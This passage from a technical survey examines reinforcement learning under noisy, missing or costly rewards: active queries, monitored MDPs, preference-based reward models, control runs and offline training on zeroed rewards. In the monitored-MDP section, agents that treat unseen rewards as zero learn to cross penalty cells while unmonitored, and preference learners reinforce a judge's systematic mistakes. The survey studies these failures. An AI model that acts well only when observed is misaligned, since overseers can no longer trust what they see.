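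| PPO, Reacher, 2025 | 2 | 2.6 | 19,000 | 86% |
| A2C, Pong, 2018 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 18,000 | 68% |
| PPO, HalfCheetah, 2018 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 11,000 | 37% |
| PPO, HalfCheetah, 2018 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 4,900 | 24% |
| A2C, Pong, 2018 | 0.2 | 11.7 | 4,600 | 20% |
| PPO, HalfCheetah, 2018 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2,800 | 8% |
| A2C, Pong, 2018 | 0.3 | 17.6 | 2,100 | 1% |

Performance falls almost steadily as the number of comparisons decreases, from no loss above 200,000 to nearly total loss around 2,000. The results show no clear pattern when sorted by σ. The ratio σ/δ alone orders them less well than the number of comparisons does, because A2C had ten times as many training steps on Pong as PPO had on HalfCheetah in 2018.

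The agreement may be partly luck. The 2018 HalfCheetah rows assume that the code divided rewards by 20, and the Pong rows assume 1,800 decisions per game. If either number is off by a factor of two, the number of comparisons changes fourfold. The unit also doesn't account for changes to the average reward or for the repeated use of stored errors in a replay buffer. That reuse could make SAC and DQN less tolerant than their number of comparisons suggests.

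The pattern is still useful for choosing noise scales before a test. If it holds, PPO trained for 2 million steps on HalfCheetah should start to lose a substantial part of its score near σ = 5 and have almost none left near σ = 20. SAC trained for 1 million steps should reach the same points near σ = 12 and σ = 47, both far above the noise in any of these tests.

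## When rewards are seen only sometimes or at a cost

In the tests so far, the agent received a number after every action, even if the number was wrong. Sometimes no reward arrives at all, because a sensor doesn't cover the room or the person judging the agent has gone home. What this does to learning depends on how the experiment handles the gap:

| Design | What the agent stores for a reward it didn't see | Main risk |
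|---|---|---|
| Recorded as zero | 0 | Unseen penalties look harmless |
| Marked as missing | A "no reward seen" symbol, ⊥ | The agent learns nothing about actions whose rewards it never sees |
| Available at a price | ⊥, unless the agent pays a cost c | The agent learns never to pay |

### Reweighting the rewards that arrive

Suppose an agent sees each reward with probability 0.1 and otherwise receives zero. A true reward r then averages 0.1r. Multiplying every reward that arrives by 10 repairs the average, because 0.1 × 10r = r. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

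0.1 × (10r)² − r² = 9r²

Suppose an agent sees a fixed reward r with probability p. If unseen rewards count as zero and seen rewards are divided by p to keep the average at r, the variance is (1/p − 1)r². A reward of 1 that is seen 10% of the time therefore has a standard deviation of 3.

Reweighting, like the surrogate reward, restores the scale but enlarges the noise by the same factor, so the standard deviation is three times the average with or without it. If the rewards also carry Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the variance of the reweighted reward becomes 9r² + 10σ², where r is the true reward. Even a step with a true reward of 0 then has a standard deviation of about 3.2σ.

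Marking which rewards are missing works better than reweighting the ones the agent sees. In the three-square corridor, the correct estimate is 1. If an agent leaves the corridor ten times and averages the reweighted rewards, its estimate equals the number of rewards it saw, which is 0 with a probability of 35 per cent, 1 with 39 per cent, and 2 or more with 26 per cent. An agent that averages only the rewards it saw has the correct estimate after seeing one reward.

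Recording unseen rewards as zero does more damage when some rewards are easier to see than others. An action worth 1 whose reward the agent sees a tenth of the time averages 0.1, while an action worth 0.5 whose reward it sees half the time averages 0.25, so the worse action looks better. Dividing each observed reward by the probability of seeing it would fix this, but the experimenter has to know those probabilities, and the method can't recover a reward that is never seen. Romoff and colleagues deleted rewards at the same rate everywhere, which is a mild case.

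When missing rewards are marked as missing, the algorithm needs some changes. DQN can leave transitions with missing rewards out of its updates. PPO adds up consecutive rewards, so the missing ones have to be filled in, usually with a reward estimator's predictions.

### Why an agent may never pay

In active reinforcement learning, the agent chooses both an action and whether to pay a query cost c to see the reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), first presented at a workshop in 2016, defines the objective as the sum of all true rewards, seen or unseen, minus the total query cost. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) gives the example of a medical trial in which the treatments are cheap, but having doctors evaluate the result costs £5,000 for each additional patient.

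Observing a reward doesn't change it, so querying lowers an action's value by exactly the query cost, c. A Q-learner that correctly estimates an action's value with and without a query will stop querying, even if it doesn't know which action is best. Querying helps the agent choose better later, but an ordinary Q-function doesn't account for this benefit because the state doesn't include what the agent knows.

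Common exploration methods don't help when observing rewards has a cost. An optimistic agent assumes high rewards wherever it is uncertain. An agent using Thompson sampling draws one plausible version of the task at random and acts as if it were true. Both agents plan as though they already knew the task, so they see no reason to accept the cost of observing rewards.

For a bandit, the best strategy is to pay for a while and then stop for good. If a query isn't worth its cost now, it will be worth even less later, when fewer pulls remain to use the answer. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop. The agent keeps paying as long as

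c × m < α × (expected loss from committing to the current favourite)

Here m is a rough estimate of how many more queries it would take to change the agent's choice of action, and α is an adjustable constant.

One of the test bandits used by Krueger and colleagues has six arms. The best gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, the second-best with probability 0.5, and the other four with probability 0.4. By the bandit formula used for bsuite, telling the best two arms apart takes about 90 queries of each. At a query cost of c = 2, this would cost 360 in total, while pulling the second-best arm 10,000 times instead of the best would lose 2,000 in expected reward. At c = 50, the higher cost they also tried, the same queries would cost 9,000, more than choosing the wrong arm would lose. Their rule never quite beat the best alternative at either cost, but it was more robust to the change in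 cost.

In tasks with several states, some rewards aren't worth observing, however small the query cost. If every policy must pass through a state, that state's reward can't affect the choice of policy. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a long path that forks only at the end. Methods that estimated the value of querying each reward separately did better because they didn't query rewards along the path. On a ten-state chain with a high query cost, never querying rewards did remarkably well.

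### Planning when to ask

Schulze and Evans treat the agent's knowledge as part of the state, so a query can have value for the information it provides. Their algorithm, BAMCP++, simulates many possible futures and compares those with and without a query. An earlier version, BAMCP, almost never made queries because its simulated futures ended in poor play that didn't use the answers, which made the answers appear worthless. BAMCP++ trains a Q-learner within each simulation, so later simulated steps can use what a query revealed.

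With two arms that paid off 20 and 80 per cent of the time and a query cost of 0.5, BAMCP++ came close to the best possible score once it had more than 15 pulls. On larger tasks, Schulze and Evans compared it with the mind-changing rule and with "First-N", which pays for each action in each state the first N times:

| Task | BAMCP++ | First-N | Mind-changing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random tasks | 60.2 | 55.7 | 48.5 |
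| Late fork, 4 steps, 30 episodes | 28.2 | 26.1 | 25.1 |
| Early fork, 5 steps, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 42.9 | 39.3 |

BAMCP++ had an advantage on the random tasks because it was given the distribution that generated them. The early fork has only ten states, but 200,000 simulations per decision were too few to cover the possible futures over 250 steps. On that task, a crude rule that pays to see the reward a fixed number of times did better than planning. Neither study used a deep network to choose when to pay.

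### Monitored tasks and the unseen penalty

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the monitored Markov decision process, or Mon-MDP. It splits the problem into an environment, which always generates a true reward, and a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor has its own states, actions and rewards, so a fixed penalty for seeing a reward is a special case. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, for example, the spill is just as bad as when the owner is watching, but the robot receives ⊥ (no visible reward) instead of a penalty. The agent has to maximise the true environment reward plus the monitor reward, which is often negative.

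They tested several versions of Q-learning on a 3-by-3 grid with a goal worth 1 and, in two of the three tasks, penalty cells worth −10. Monitoring cost 0.2 per step. In the third task, the agent had to press a button to switch it on or off. With 100 seeds, each method consistently learned the same behaviour:

| Treatment of ⊥ | Grid with penalties | Grid with penalties and a button |
|---|---|---|
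| Replace with 0 | Crosses penalty cells unmonitored, asks for monitoring at the goal | Crosses penalty cells to switch monitoring on, then goes to the goal |
| Skip the update | Asks for monitoring at every step | Moves at random when monitoring is off |
| Use a reward estimator | Best policy | Best policy |

Replacing unobserved rewards (⊥) with 0 teaches the agent to avoid being observed. A path through one penalty cell appears to earn 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, although its true total is −9.2. The reward estimator avoids this problem because it predicts the environment reward from the environment alone, so once the agent has seen a penalty with monitoring on, the estimator predicts the same penalty with monitoring off. This method is guaranteed to find the best policy in a finite task if the agent keeps exploring, can observe every environment reward in at least some circumstances, and never receives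 a false reward.

Hidden rewards can also keep an agent from exploring enough. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby, a large coin far away and a button that makes rewards visible but carries a penalty. An optimistic agent starts with high value estimates for both coins, takes the nearer one and never corrects its estimate because it sees no reward. To separate exploration from reward, the paper has the agent occasionally head for the state and action it has tried least, regardless of their estimated value. The agent does this less often as it gains experience.

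With 100 seeds, this was the only method that found the best policy in most runs on every task. The other methods struggled even when the monitor only hid half of the non-zero rewards at random. They also used a reward estimator, but its early errors led them to avoid the places where they could have corrected it.

Some rewards stay invisible however the agent explores. *Beyond Optimism* excludes these cases, but *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) handles them by having the agent assume the worst about rewards it can never observe. If one path leads to gold and another to something unobservable, the agent takes the gold. It avoids a snake that might be hidden on the other path, but would also miss a treasure hidden there.

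### What happens with a deep network

The Mon-MDP studies of 2024 and 2025 stored their estimates in tables. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replaced the tables with neural networks and trained DQN to water plants on a 10-by-10 grid. Watering a dry plant earns 1, watering a wet one −1 and spilling water on the floor −0.2. Seeing a reward carries a penalty of 0.2. Over ten seeds, DQN with a reward estimator came close to the best possible return and soon stopped requesting to see rewards. Treating unseen rewards as zero did worse, as did skipping updates when the reward was unseen.

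The two failures reported for the plant task are the reverse of those in the small grid. In the grid, the agent that filled in zeros paid to see the reward only when a positive one was coming, and the agent that skipped updates paid constantly. In the plant task, the zero-filling agent reportedly paid constantly and the skipping agent paid only when watering. The grid result makes more sense, because a zero-filling agent gains 0.8 by paying when it waters a dry plant and loses 0.2 by paying when it walks. The labels may be swapped in the later paper, and its released code should show whether they are.

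In another test, the agent could see rewards only in the left half of the room. A table could never learn the rewards on the right, but the network extended its predictions to that half, and the agent earned about as much there as on the left. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then placed cacti on the right, with a penalty of 1 for watering one. The agent watered the cacti about as often as it watered the plants, because it had never seen that penalty.

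They measure this failure by dividing the estimator's squared error on unseen rewards by its squared error on seen ones. The ratio was about 1 without cacti and over 2 billion with them. The second ratio is so large mainly because the error on seen rewards was almost zero. Predicting 1 for a cactus instead of −1 gives a squared error of only 4.

As a remedy, they trained 500 reward estimators and optimised the policy for the most pessimistic of ten drawn at random. Over 30 random seeds, the cautious agent watered one unfamiliar kind of plant about a fifth as often as the ordinary agent did, and still watered the familiar plants. This works only where the estimators disagree, because if all 500 made the same error, even the most pessimistic would be wrong.

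These environments are still small grids with discrete actions. Mohammedalamen and Bowling leave PPO, SAC and false observed rewards to future work, so their results don't show how a deep agent performs when rewards are both noisy and often missing.

*Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses deep networks for a related problem, where the reward function is known but takes a lot of computation to evaluate. The method trains the agent on estimated rewards and selects some states for real evaluation, to improve the estimates for the states the agent visits. The agent doesn't choose whether to have the real reward evaluated, so it can't learn when to go without it.

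### Atari and MuJoCo agents that learn from comparisons

The largest experiments with scarce feedback also take that decision away from the agent. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, hid the true reward completely and asked people to compare short clips of the agent's behaviour. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted and trained on predicted rewards, using A2C on Atari and TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, on MuJoCo.
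2. A person watched two clips of one to two seconds and chose the better one, called it a tie or declined to compare them.
3. A reward estimator learned to predict these choices.

The estimator adds up its predicted rewards over each clip. If the first clip's total is higher by d, the predicted probability that the person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The program trained several estimators on different samples of the answers and showed the person the pairs on which the estimators' predictions differed most. In some tasks, choosing pairs this way lowered performance.

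People gave 700 answers for each MuJoCo task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. The answers covered less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions. At three to five seconds per answer, 700 answers take 35 minutes to an hour.

On MuJoCo, agents trained on 700 answers did nearly as well in most tasks as agents trained on the true reward. The Atari games were harder. Agents trained on simulated answers based on the game score came near the true-reward result on BeamRider and Pong, but not on Breakout or Space Invaders. On Q*bert, the agent trained on human answers failed to clear the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. On Enduro, a driving game, human answers worked better than the true reward because people gave credit for progress towards overtaking a car, while the score increased only after the agent had passed it.

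The Enduro result shows why human answers are a poor test of noise tolerance. They can differ from the game score because people make mistakes or because they reward something more useful. A simulated judge separates these causes, since an experimenter can introduce wrong answers at a chosen rate and keep everything else fixed. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) also generated preferences from the game score, and it added human demonstrations because early clips of a poor agent can be too similar to teach much.

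*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a benchmark. Its simulated teachers have various irrational habits, including answering wrongly at a fixed rate, and it measures both performance and robustness to these habits. Lee and colleagues found that wrong answers could seriously hurt algorithms that learned well from a perfect teacher.

### Random mistakes and systematic ones

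A reward estimator averages out random mistakes because it has to fit many answers about similar clips. If people choose the better of two clips 90 per cent of the time, the estimator fits their answers best by predicting that choice with probability 0.9, which corresponds to a predicted difference of d = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. If 30 per cent of answers are wrong, d falls to about 0.85. As with flipped rewards, the estimator still rates the better clip higher as long as fewer than half the answers are wrong.

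Mistaken answers average out only when there is enough data. With nine answers about similar clips, the majority is wrong less than 0.1 per cent of the time if each answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, but about 10 per cent of the time if that chance is 30 per cent. A few hundred answers spread over many kinds of behaviour may leave only one or two for each, and a flexible network can then memorise the mistakes.

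Christiano and colleagues also limited the influence of any single answer by assuming that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time. A wrong answer about an obvious pair, with d = 10, would otherwise add 10 to the estimator's loss, but under this assumption no answer can add more than −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a more recent approach that trains the policy directly on comparisons between clips. The loss makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other clip. Random errors again weaken the preference without reversing it, as long as most answers are right. But the loss doesn't account for mistakes, so a wrong answer about a pair the policy already ranks confidently can have a large effect.

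None of this helps when the mistakes always favour the same behaviour. Suppose a judge always prefers clips of a robot sliding on its back to clips of it running, and such pairs make up 10 per cent of the total. The overall error rate is still 10 per cent, but every answer comparing sliding with running is wrong. The estimator correctly learns the judge's preference, and the agent starts to slide. More clips then show sliding, and the judge gives more wrong answers.

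Christiano and colleagues found that collecting a judge's answers throughout training kept agents from exploiting weaknesses in the reward estimator. This works when the estimator is wrong and the judge is right, because new clips expose the estimator's error, but new answers from a mistaken judge only reinforce the mistake. Researchers could measure the difference by training agents with a simulated judge that gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong, with the errors random in one run and confined to a particular behaviour in another, and comparing the agents' true scores.

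## Control runs: how well agents score when the reward says nothing

In some tasks, an agent can score well above random play even when its rewards contain no information about the task, so a retained score of 80 per cent may not mean that the agent learned most of its task from noisy rewards. To check, an experimenter needs a control run, which trains the same agent on an uninformative reward, such as zero, a constant or random numbers, and then scores it on true rewards. If the control agent does no better than random play, the experimenter can attribute the retained score to learning from the noisy rewards. If it does much better, part of the retained score comes from the design of the task, the recorded data or the algorithm.

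### Games that pay for staying alive

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that an artificial reward of +1 for every step alive is enough for a high score in Breakout, because the ball breaks bricks for as long as the player keeps it in play. If the reward per step is negative, the agent tries to end the episode quickly instead. They make this point as a remark and don't report an experiment on it. In tests that flip 0/1 rewards at a rate of 0.5, the rewards carry no information about scoring, but a Breakout agent could still do well because longer games earn more reward.

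To exclude this effect from their own experiment, Burda and colleagues removed the end-of-episode signal along with the game's rewards. Normally, the agent's value estimate stops at a death. In their version, it continues into the next game, so the only penalty for dying is whatever the agent loses by going back to the start.

They trained PPO on a curiosity reward, which works as follows:

1. A network converts each screen into a short list of numbers, called features.
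2. A second network predicts the next screen's features from the current screen and the action.
3. The agent's reward is the squared error of this prediction.

Familiar situations become predictable and stop earning rewards, so the agent seeks out new ones. The features came either from a network with fixed random weights or from one trained to work out which action the agent had taken between two screens. The researchers ran both versions on 48 Atari games, usually with three seeds, and used the game score only for evaluation.

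Agents with trained features beat random play in 75 per cent of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70 per cent. A figure caption gives 71 and 67 per cent for most of the training period. In Breakout, hitting more bricks creates more complicated patterns, while losing returns the agent to a wall it has seen many times. In Super Mario Bros., a larger run found 11 levels. The method failed in Atlantis and Ice Hockey, where exploring has little to do with scoring, and some agents did worse than random play. In Pong, games became longer but scores levelled off, because the agent kept the ball bouncing instead of winning points.

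These results show that a rising game score doesn't prove an agent learned from the game's rewards. They don't show what an agent would score on a constant or random reward, because a curiosity reward still distinguishes between actions. Beating random play is also a weak test. A low score from an agent trained on curiosity doesn't prove that agents need the game's rewards to do well, because curiosity can itself hinder learning. When Burda and colleagues put a television with random channels into a maze, learning slowed drastically because changing the channel always produced something unpredictable.

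Noise that leaves the average reward unchanged gives no such bonus for survival. A2C lost nearly all of its Breakout score under Romoff and colleagues' heavier Gaussian noise, so agents that fail to learn don't always score well in that game. A constant-reward control matters most for flips and other perturbations that raise the average reward of steps that would otherwise earn nothing.

### Freeway and memorised sequences

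In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and earns a point for each crossing. Moving up nearly all the time works well, while random moves up and down mostly cancel out and almost never get the chicken across. Because the retained score counts random play as zero, a policy as simple as moving up nearly all the time can score far above zero.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports a score of 32.2 for DQN on Freeway. If always pressing "up" scored 20, an agent that had learned only to press "up" would have a retained score of about 62 per cent. Training on random rewards could produce such an agent by accident, if it left the network with a slight preference for the same action on every screen. Freeway has three useful actions (up, down and stay), so perhaps one seed in three would look like a success. This pattern would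 be visible in the scores for individual seeds but not in their average.

A different shortcut exploits the original Atari emulator, which always produces the same game from the same actions. Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute, which stores the sequences it has tried, repeats the best one and occasionally inserts a random action to look for improvements. It is an open-loop method, meaning that it follows a plan without reacting to what happens on the screen. To defeat it, they introduced sticky actions, with a 25 per cent chance on each frame of repeating the previous action. The table gives average scores near the end of 50 million frames of training:

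| Game | Brute, original | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, original | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Sticky actions delay a new action by only a third of a frame on average, which hardly affects an agent that responds to the screen. But a memorised sequence with ten changes of action has only a 6 per cent chance of running without a delay. An agent that always moves up is unaffected, because the repeated action is the same as the new one. Machado and colleagues also note that starting with a random number of idle steps, another common precaution, has no effect in Freeway.

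The Brute learns from true rewards, so it can't replace a control run with an uninformative reward, but it shows how much an agent can score without reacting to the game. In a deterministic game, an agent that repeats the same sequence of actions collects the same true rewards at the same steps, so it can average out random errors in the reward. Without sticky actions, a noise test may therefore make an agent look more tolerant than it would be in a less predictable task. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for Atari agents, uses sticky actions by default, and its paper reports that they typically lower scores. The clean, noisy and control runs all need the same sticky-action setting.

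Simulated robots have an open-loop baseline too. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) uses a controller that moves each joint rhythmically, setting its desired position to a sin(θ(t) + φ) + b. The controller has only tens of parameters, ignores the robot's state, and learns from the total reward of each episode. It is a useful comparison for an agent that still walks after training on noisy rewards, because walking may take much less learning than the size of the agent's network suggests.

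### Offline agents trained on the wrong rewards

The strongest evidence from control runs comes from agents trained offline, on recorded transitions. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every recorded reward with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its negative. They tested five algorithms on recordings of Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah from D4RL, a standard collection, made with policies ranging from random to expert. Each result covers ten seeds, with 50 test episodes per seed.

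The table shows scores for CQL and for ATAC, which trains its policy against a deliberately pessimistic value network. Random play scores 0 and an expert scores 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" data come from the many earlier policies in its training.

| Recordings | Algorithm | True rewards | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
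| Hopper, medium-replay | ATAC | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | CQL | 79.7 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | CQL | 57.2 | 43.2 | 43.5 | 42.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | CQL | 30.7 | 1.0 | -1.4 | -5.4 |

On the medium Hopper data, ATAC scored higher with zero rewards than with true ones. It did more than copy the recordings, which averaged 44.3. A policy trained to imitate them scored 53.3.

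Li and colleagues explain this through pessimism. An offline agent can't try an unfamiliar action to see what happens, so many algorithms assign low values to actions and states that are missing from the data. In effect, the agent solves this problem:

maximise the recorded reward, subject to staying within the recorded states and actions

When every recorded reward is zero, the agent is guided only by the constraint to stay within the data. In the Hopper recordings, an episode ends when the robot falls, and Li and colleagues removed those final transitions before training on wrong rewards. Falling therefore takes the agent outside the data, so it has to stay upright, which the recorded robot does by hopping forward. With zero rewards, ATAC's agents lasted 999.7 steps on average out of a possible 1,000, compared with 457 in the recordings and 808 after training on true rewards. An imitator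 doesn't plan ahead to stay within the data, so it also copies actions that lead to a fall.

The same mechanism explains why negated rewards did so little harm. Hopper's true reward includes 1 point for every step the agent stays upright, so the negated reward penalises standing. An agent that could try things out would learn to fall quickly, but the offline agent's data contains no falls to learn from.

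Pessimism doesn't help much when the data contain many different behaviours. The medium-replay recordings mix good and bad policies, so ATAC needed the true reward to choose between them. In HalfCheetah, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, and an agent that stays within the data only matches its typical quality. CQL therefore scored 43.2 from medium recordings and close to 0 from random ones. The medium score is still 76 per cent of what CQL scored with true rewards, and a researcher running a noise experiment could easily mistake that for tolerance.

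CQL collapsed on the Hopper data mostly because the final transitions were removed. Without them, it scored only 4.4 even with true rewards. ATAC scored 99.4 under the same conditions, so its drop to 65.7 with zero rewards reflects the missing reward information.

Li and colleagues also chose each algorithm's degree of pessimism separately for each type of reward, using true scores from two extra seeds. This gave the zero-reward agents some indirect help from the true reward, so controls with fixed settings might score lower.

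Li and colleagues' robot-arm tests show how much data processing can matter. On Meta-World, a set of manipulation tasks, CQL closed a drawer in 91 per cent of attempts after training on true rewards and in 99 per cent after training with every reward set to zero. Its success rate at opening a door fell from 82 to 7 per cent with the same change. The researchers had marked successful recordings as finished when the arm reached its goal, so the algorithms could distinguish them from recordings that ran out of time. They note that the original environment lacks this signal and would generally not give agents the same advantage.

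They recommend training on wrong rewards as a regular part of evaluating offline algorithms. Farebrother and colleagues used CQL on recorded Atari games to compare loss functions under reward noise, and that comparison should include the same control. If CQL scored well on those recordings with zero rewards, a slow decline in score under noise would be weak evidence that a loss function handles noise well.

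### Labelling a million transitions with zero

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used zero rewards on purpose. They combined 10,000 Hopper transitions that had true rewards with a million that had none, and labelled the extra ones with zero. About 99 per cent of the rewards in the training data were therefore zeros that the researchers had filled in. The scores below are averages over ten seeds:

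| Data with true rewards | Extra data | No extra data | Extra data labelled zero | Extra data with true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 86.1 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |

In the first row, deleting 99 per cent of the rewards left 93 per cent of the score, which would look like extraordinary tolerance in a noise experiment. In the last row, it left only 25 per cent. The algorithm and the task are the same in both rows, so the difference comes from the quality of the recordings. With expert data plus medium data, the extra transitions lowered the score by the same amount whether their rewards were right or wrong.

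According to Yu and colleagues, false zeros bias the value estimates, but a larger dataset covers more situations and so reduces sampling error, the error from having too few examples. Their theory suggests that this reduction can outweigh the bias in long tasks, because the bias grows in proportion to the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), while the sampling error grows with its square. They also tried keeping only the extra transitions to which the agent assigned a high value. This raised the score in the worst case from 9.9 to 33.2, slightly above the 28.7 without extra data.

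Filling in the missing rewards with a reward estimator worked less well than using zeros. With expert data plus random data, the estimator scored 67.6, compared with 78.6 for zeros in the same three-seed test. Yu and colleagues suggest that the policy favours transitions whose rewards the estimator has set too high. Labelling everything with the lowest possible reward avoids such overestimates.

### A constant reward in Hopper and HalfCheetah

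Online agents, which collect their own data, can also score points from a constant reward if their behaviour affects how long an episode lasts. Li and colleagues give Hopper's true reward as:

1 while upright + forward speed − 0.001 × (torque)²

If the reward is replaced with a constant c at every step and γ = 0.99, a Hopper agent that stays upright for 1,000 steps receives a discounted return of about 100c, while one that falls after 50 steps receives about 39.5c. The agent therefore learns to stay upright if c is positive, to fall quickly if c is negative, and neither if c is zero. In HalfCheetah, where all episodes are equally long, the agent learns nothing from a constant reward of any size.

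A Hopper that stands still for 1,000 steps earns a true score of about 1,000 from the upright bonus alone. In Khraishi and Okhrati's tests, clean PPO scored 1,470 on this task and clean SAC scored 2,928. If random play scores 20, standing still gives a retained score of 68 per cent relative to PPO and 34 per cent relative to SAC. The PPO figure is higher because clean PPO scored lower.

Balancing alone may account for part of some published scores. Under Romoff and colleagues' strongest Gaussian noise, PPO kept far more of its score on Hopper than on HalfCheetah, which would be expected if balancing is easier to learn than running. But PPO also did badly on Walker2d, where a fall ends the episode as it does in Hopper, so the pattern isn't consistent. A control agent trained on a constant reward would show how much of each score balancing can explain.

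### Which controls to run

The right controls depend on the task, but most are cheap compared with the main experiment:

1. **Fixed policies:** Score random play and, on Atari, each action held down for a whole game. There are at most 18 actions, and none of these policies needs training.
2. **Zero reward:** Train the agent with every reward set to zero. This shows what the network's starting weights and the algorithm's own habits produce.
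3. **Constant reward:** If episodes can end early, train on the average reward that the perturbation gives to an empty step. Adding a run with the opposite sign shows how strongly survival affects the score.
4. **Random reward:** Draw rewards with the same average and spread as those in the noisy run, but independently of states and actions. Shuffling the noisy run's recorded rewards is an easy way to do this.
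5. **Offline controls:** Train on zero, random and negated rewards with the same recordings, and train an imitator as well.

Each trained control should match the noisy agent in training length, settings, number of seeds and how it treats the end of an episode. Experimenters should tune the controls on true scores only if they tune the noisy agent that way too.

The control score then replaces random play in the formula for the retained score:

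adjusted retained score = (noisy score − control score) / (clean score − control score)

Suppose random play on Hopper scores 20, a clean agent 1,520 and a noisy agent 1,220. The ordinary retained score is 1,200 / 1,500, or 80 per cent. If an agent trained on a constant reward scores 1,000 by standing still, the adjusted score is (1,220 − 1,000) / (1,520 − 1,000) = 220 / 520, or 42 per cent.

The noisy agent kept 42 per cent of the score beyond what standing still earns. This isn't the share of its learning that it kept despite the noise, because it may well have learned to stand from its own rewards. The score beyond standing still is better evidence that the agent could still use the reward. Both figures belong in the results.

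The size of the correction depends on how well the control does. For an agent with an ordinary retained score of 80 per cent:

| Control's own retained score | Adjusted retained score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 80% | 0% |

A high control score also makes the adjusted retained score less precise. In the Hopper example, an error of 50 points in the noisy score changes the ordinary retained score by about 3 percentage points but the adjusted one by about 10. When the control matches or beats the clean agent, as it did for ATAC on the medium Hopper recordings, the formula no longer works, and the experimenter needs a different task or dataset to measure tolerance.

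## When noise seems to help

Some agents score higher after training on perturbed rewards than on true ones, which gives them a retained score above 1. Researchers often attribute this to exploration, because noise can make an agent try actions it would otherwise have ignored. But the reported gains come from very different changes to the reward. Some experimenters added random errors to test tolerance and unexpectedly got better scores. Others added noise to raise scores, replaced one reward function with another, or changed the size of the rewards over time. Only the unexpected gains in tolerance tests are evidence of how an agent copes with a faulty reward.

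### PPO's higher scores on Hopper

Chen and colleagues found a large accidental gain in their Gaussian noise tests. PPO improved on Hopper at every noise scale, but the same noise lowered its scores on Walker2d and Reacher:

| Task | True rewards | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,123 | 2,702 | 2,717 | 2,679 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,621 | 3,097 | 2,660 | 2,453 |
| Walker2d | 2,222 | 2,117 | 2,097 | 1,933 |
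| Reacher | -4.9 | -9.2 | -10.9 | -10.3 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that mild noise helps PPO explore on Hopper, but a weak baseline would explain their results at least as well. The gain hardly changes between σ = 1 and σ = 2, and PPO also scored about 2,700 when they moved a tenth of the rewards into other intervals. Without noise, the reward estimator scored 2,689 and GDRC scored 2,754. Nearly every mild change to the rewards therefore gives a score of about 2,700, while plain PPO on the true rewards scores lower.

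The gap between the noisy and clean scores is unlikely to be due to chance. The noisy scores have standard errors of 81 to 127, and if the clean score is about as precise, the gap is more than four standard errors.

Some of the clean runs may have learned only to stand still, which earns about 1,000 points on Hopper. If a third of the clean runs did this and the rest scored 2,700, the average would be 2,133, almost exactly the published figure. The scores of individual seeds would show whether this happened. Noise could have helped such runs learn to do more than stand still, but a better learning rate might have done the same.

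Noise can also act like a lower learning rate. When PPO normalises noisy advantages, it scales down the useful differences between them along with the noise, so the policy changes more slowly.

Khraishi and Okhrati's PPO agents also improved on Hopper at σ = 1, which makes it more plausible that the noise really helps on that task. But their SAC agents lost points on Hopper, and their PPO agents improved on Walker2d, where Chen and colleagues' PPO agents got worse. So the gain depends on the agent and its settings as well as the task.

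### Faster learning from surrogate rewards in CartPole

Wang and colleagues found that CartPole agents sometimes learned faster from surrogate rewards than from true ones when the noise was slight. They suggest that adding noise and then removing its bias creates a form of exploration.

A change in reward scale could have had the same effect. Their agents used Boltzmann exploration, which chooses actions at random but favours those with higher value estimates. With two actions, the probability of choosing the first is

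1 / (1 + e^(−(Q₁ − Q₂)/τ))

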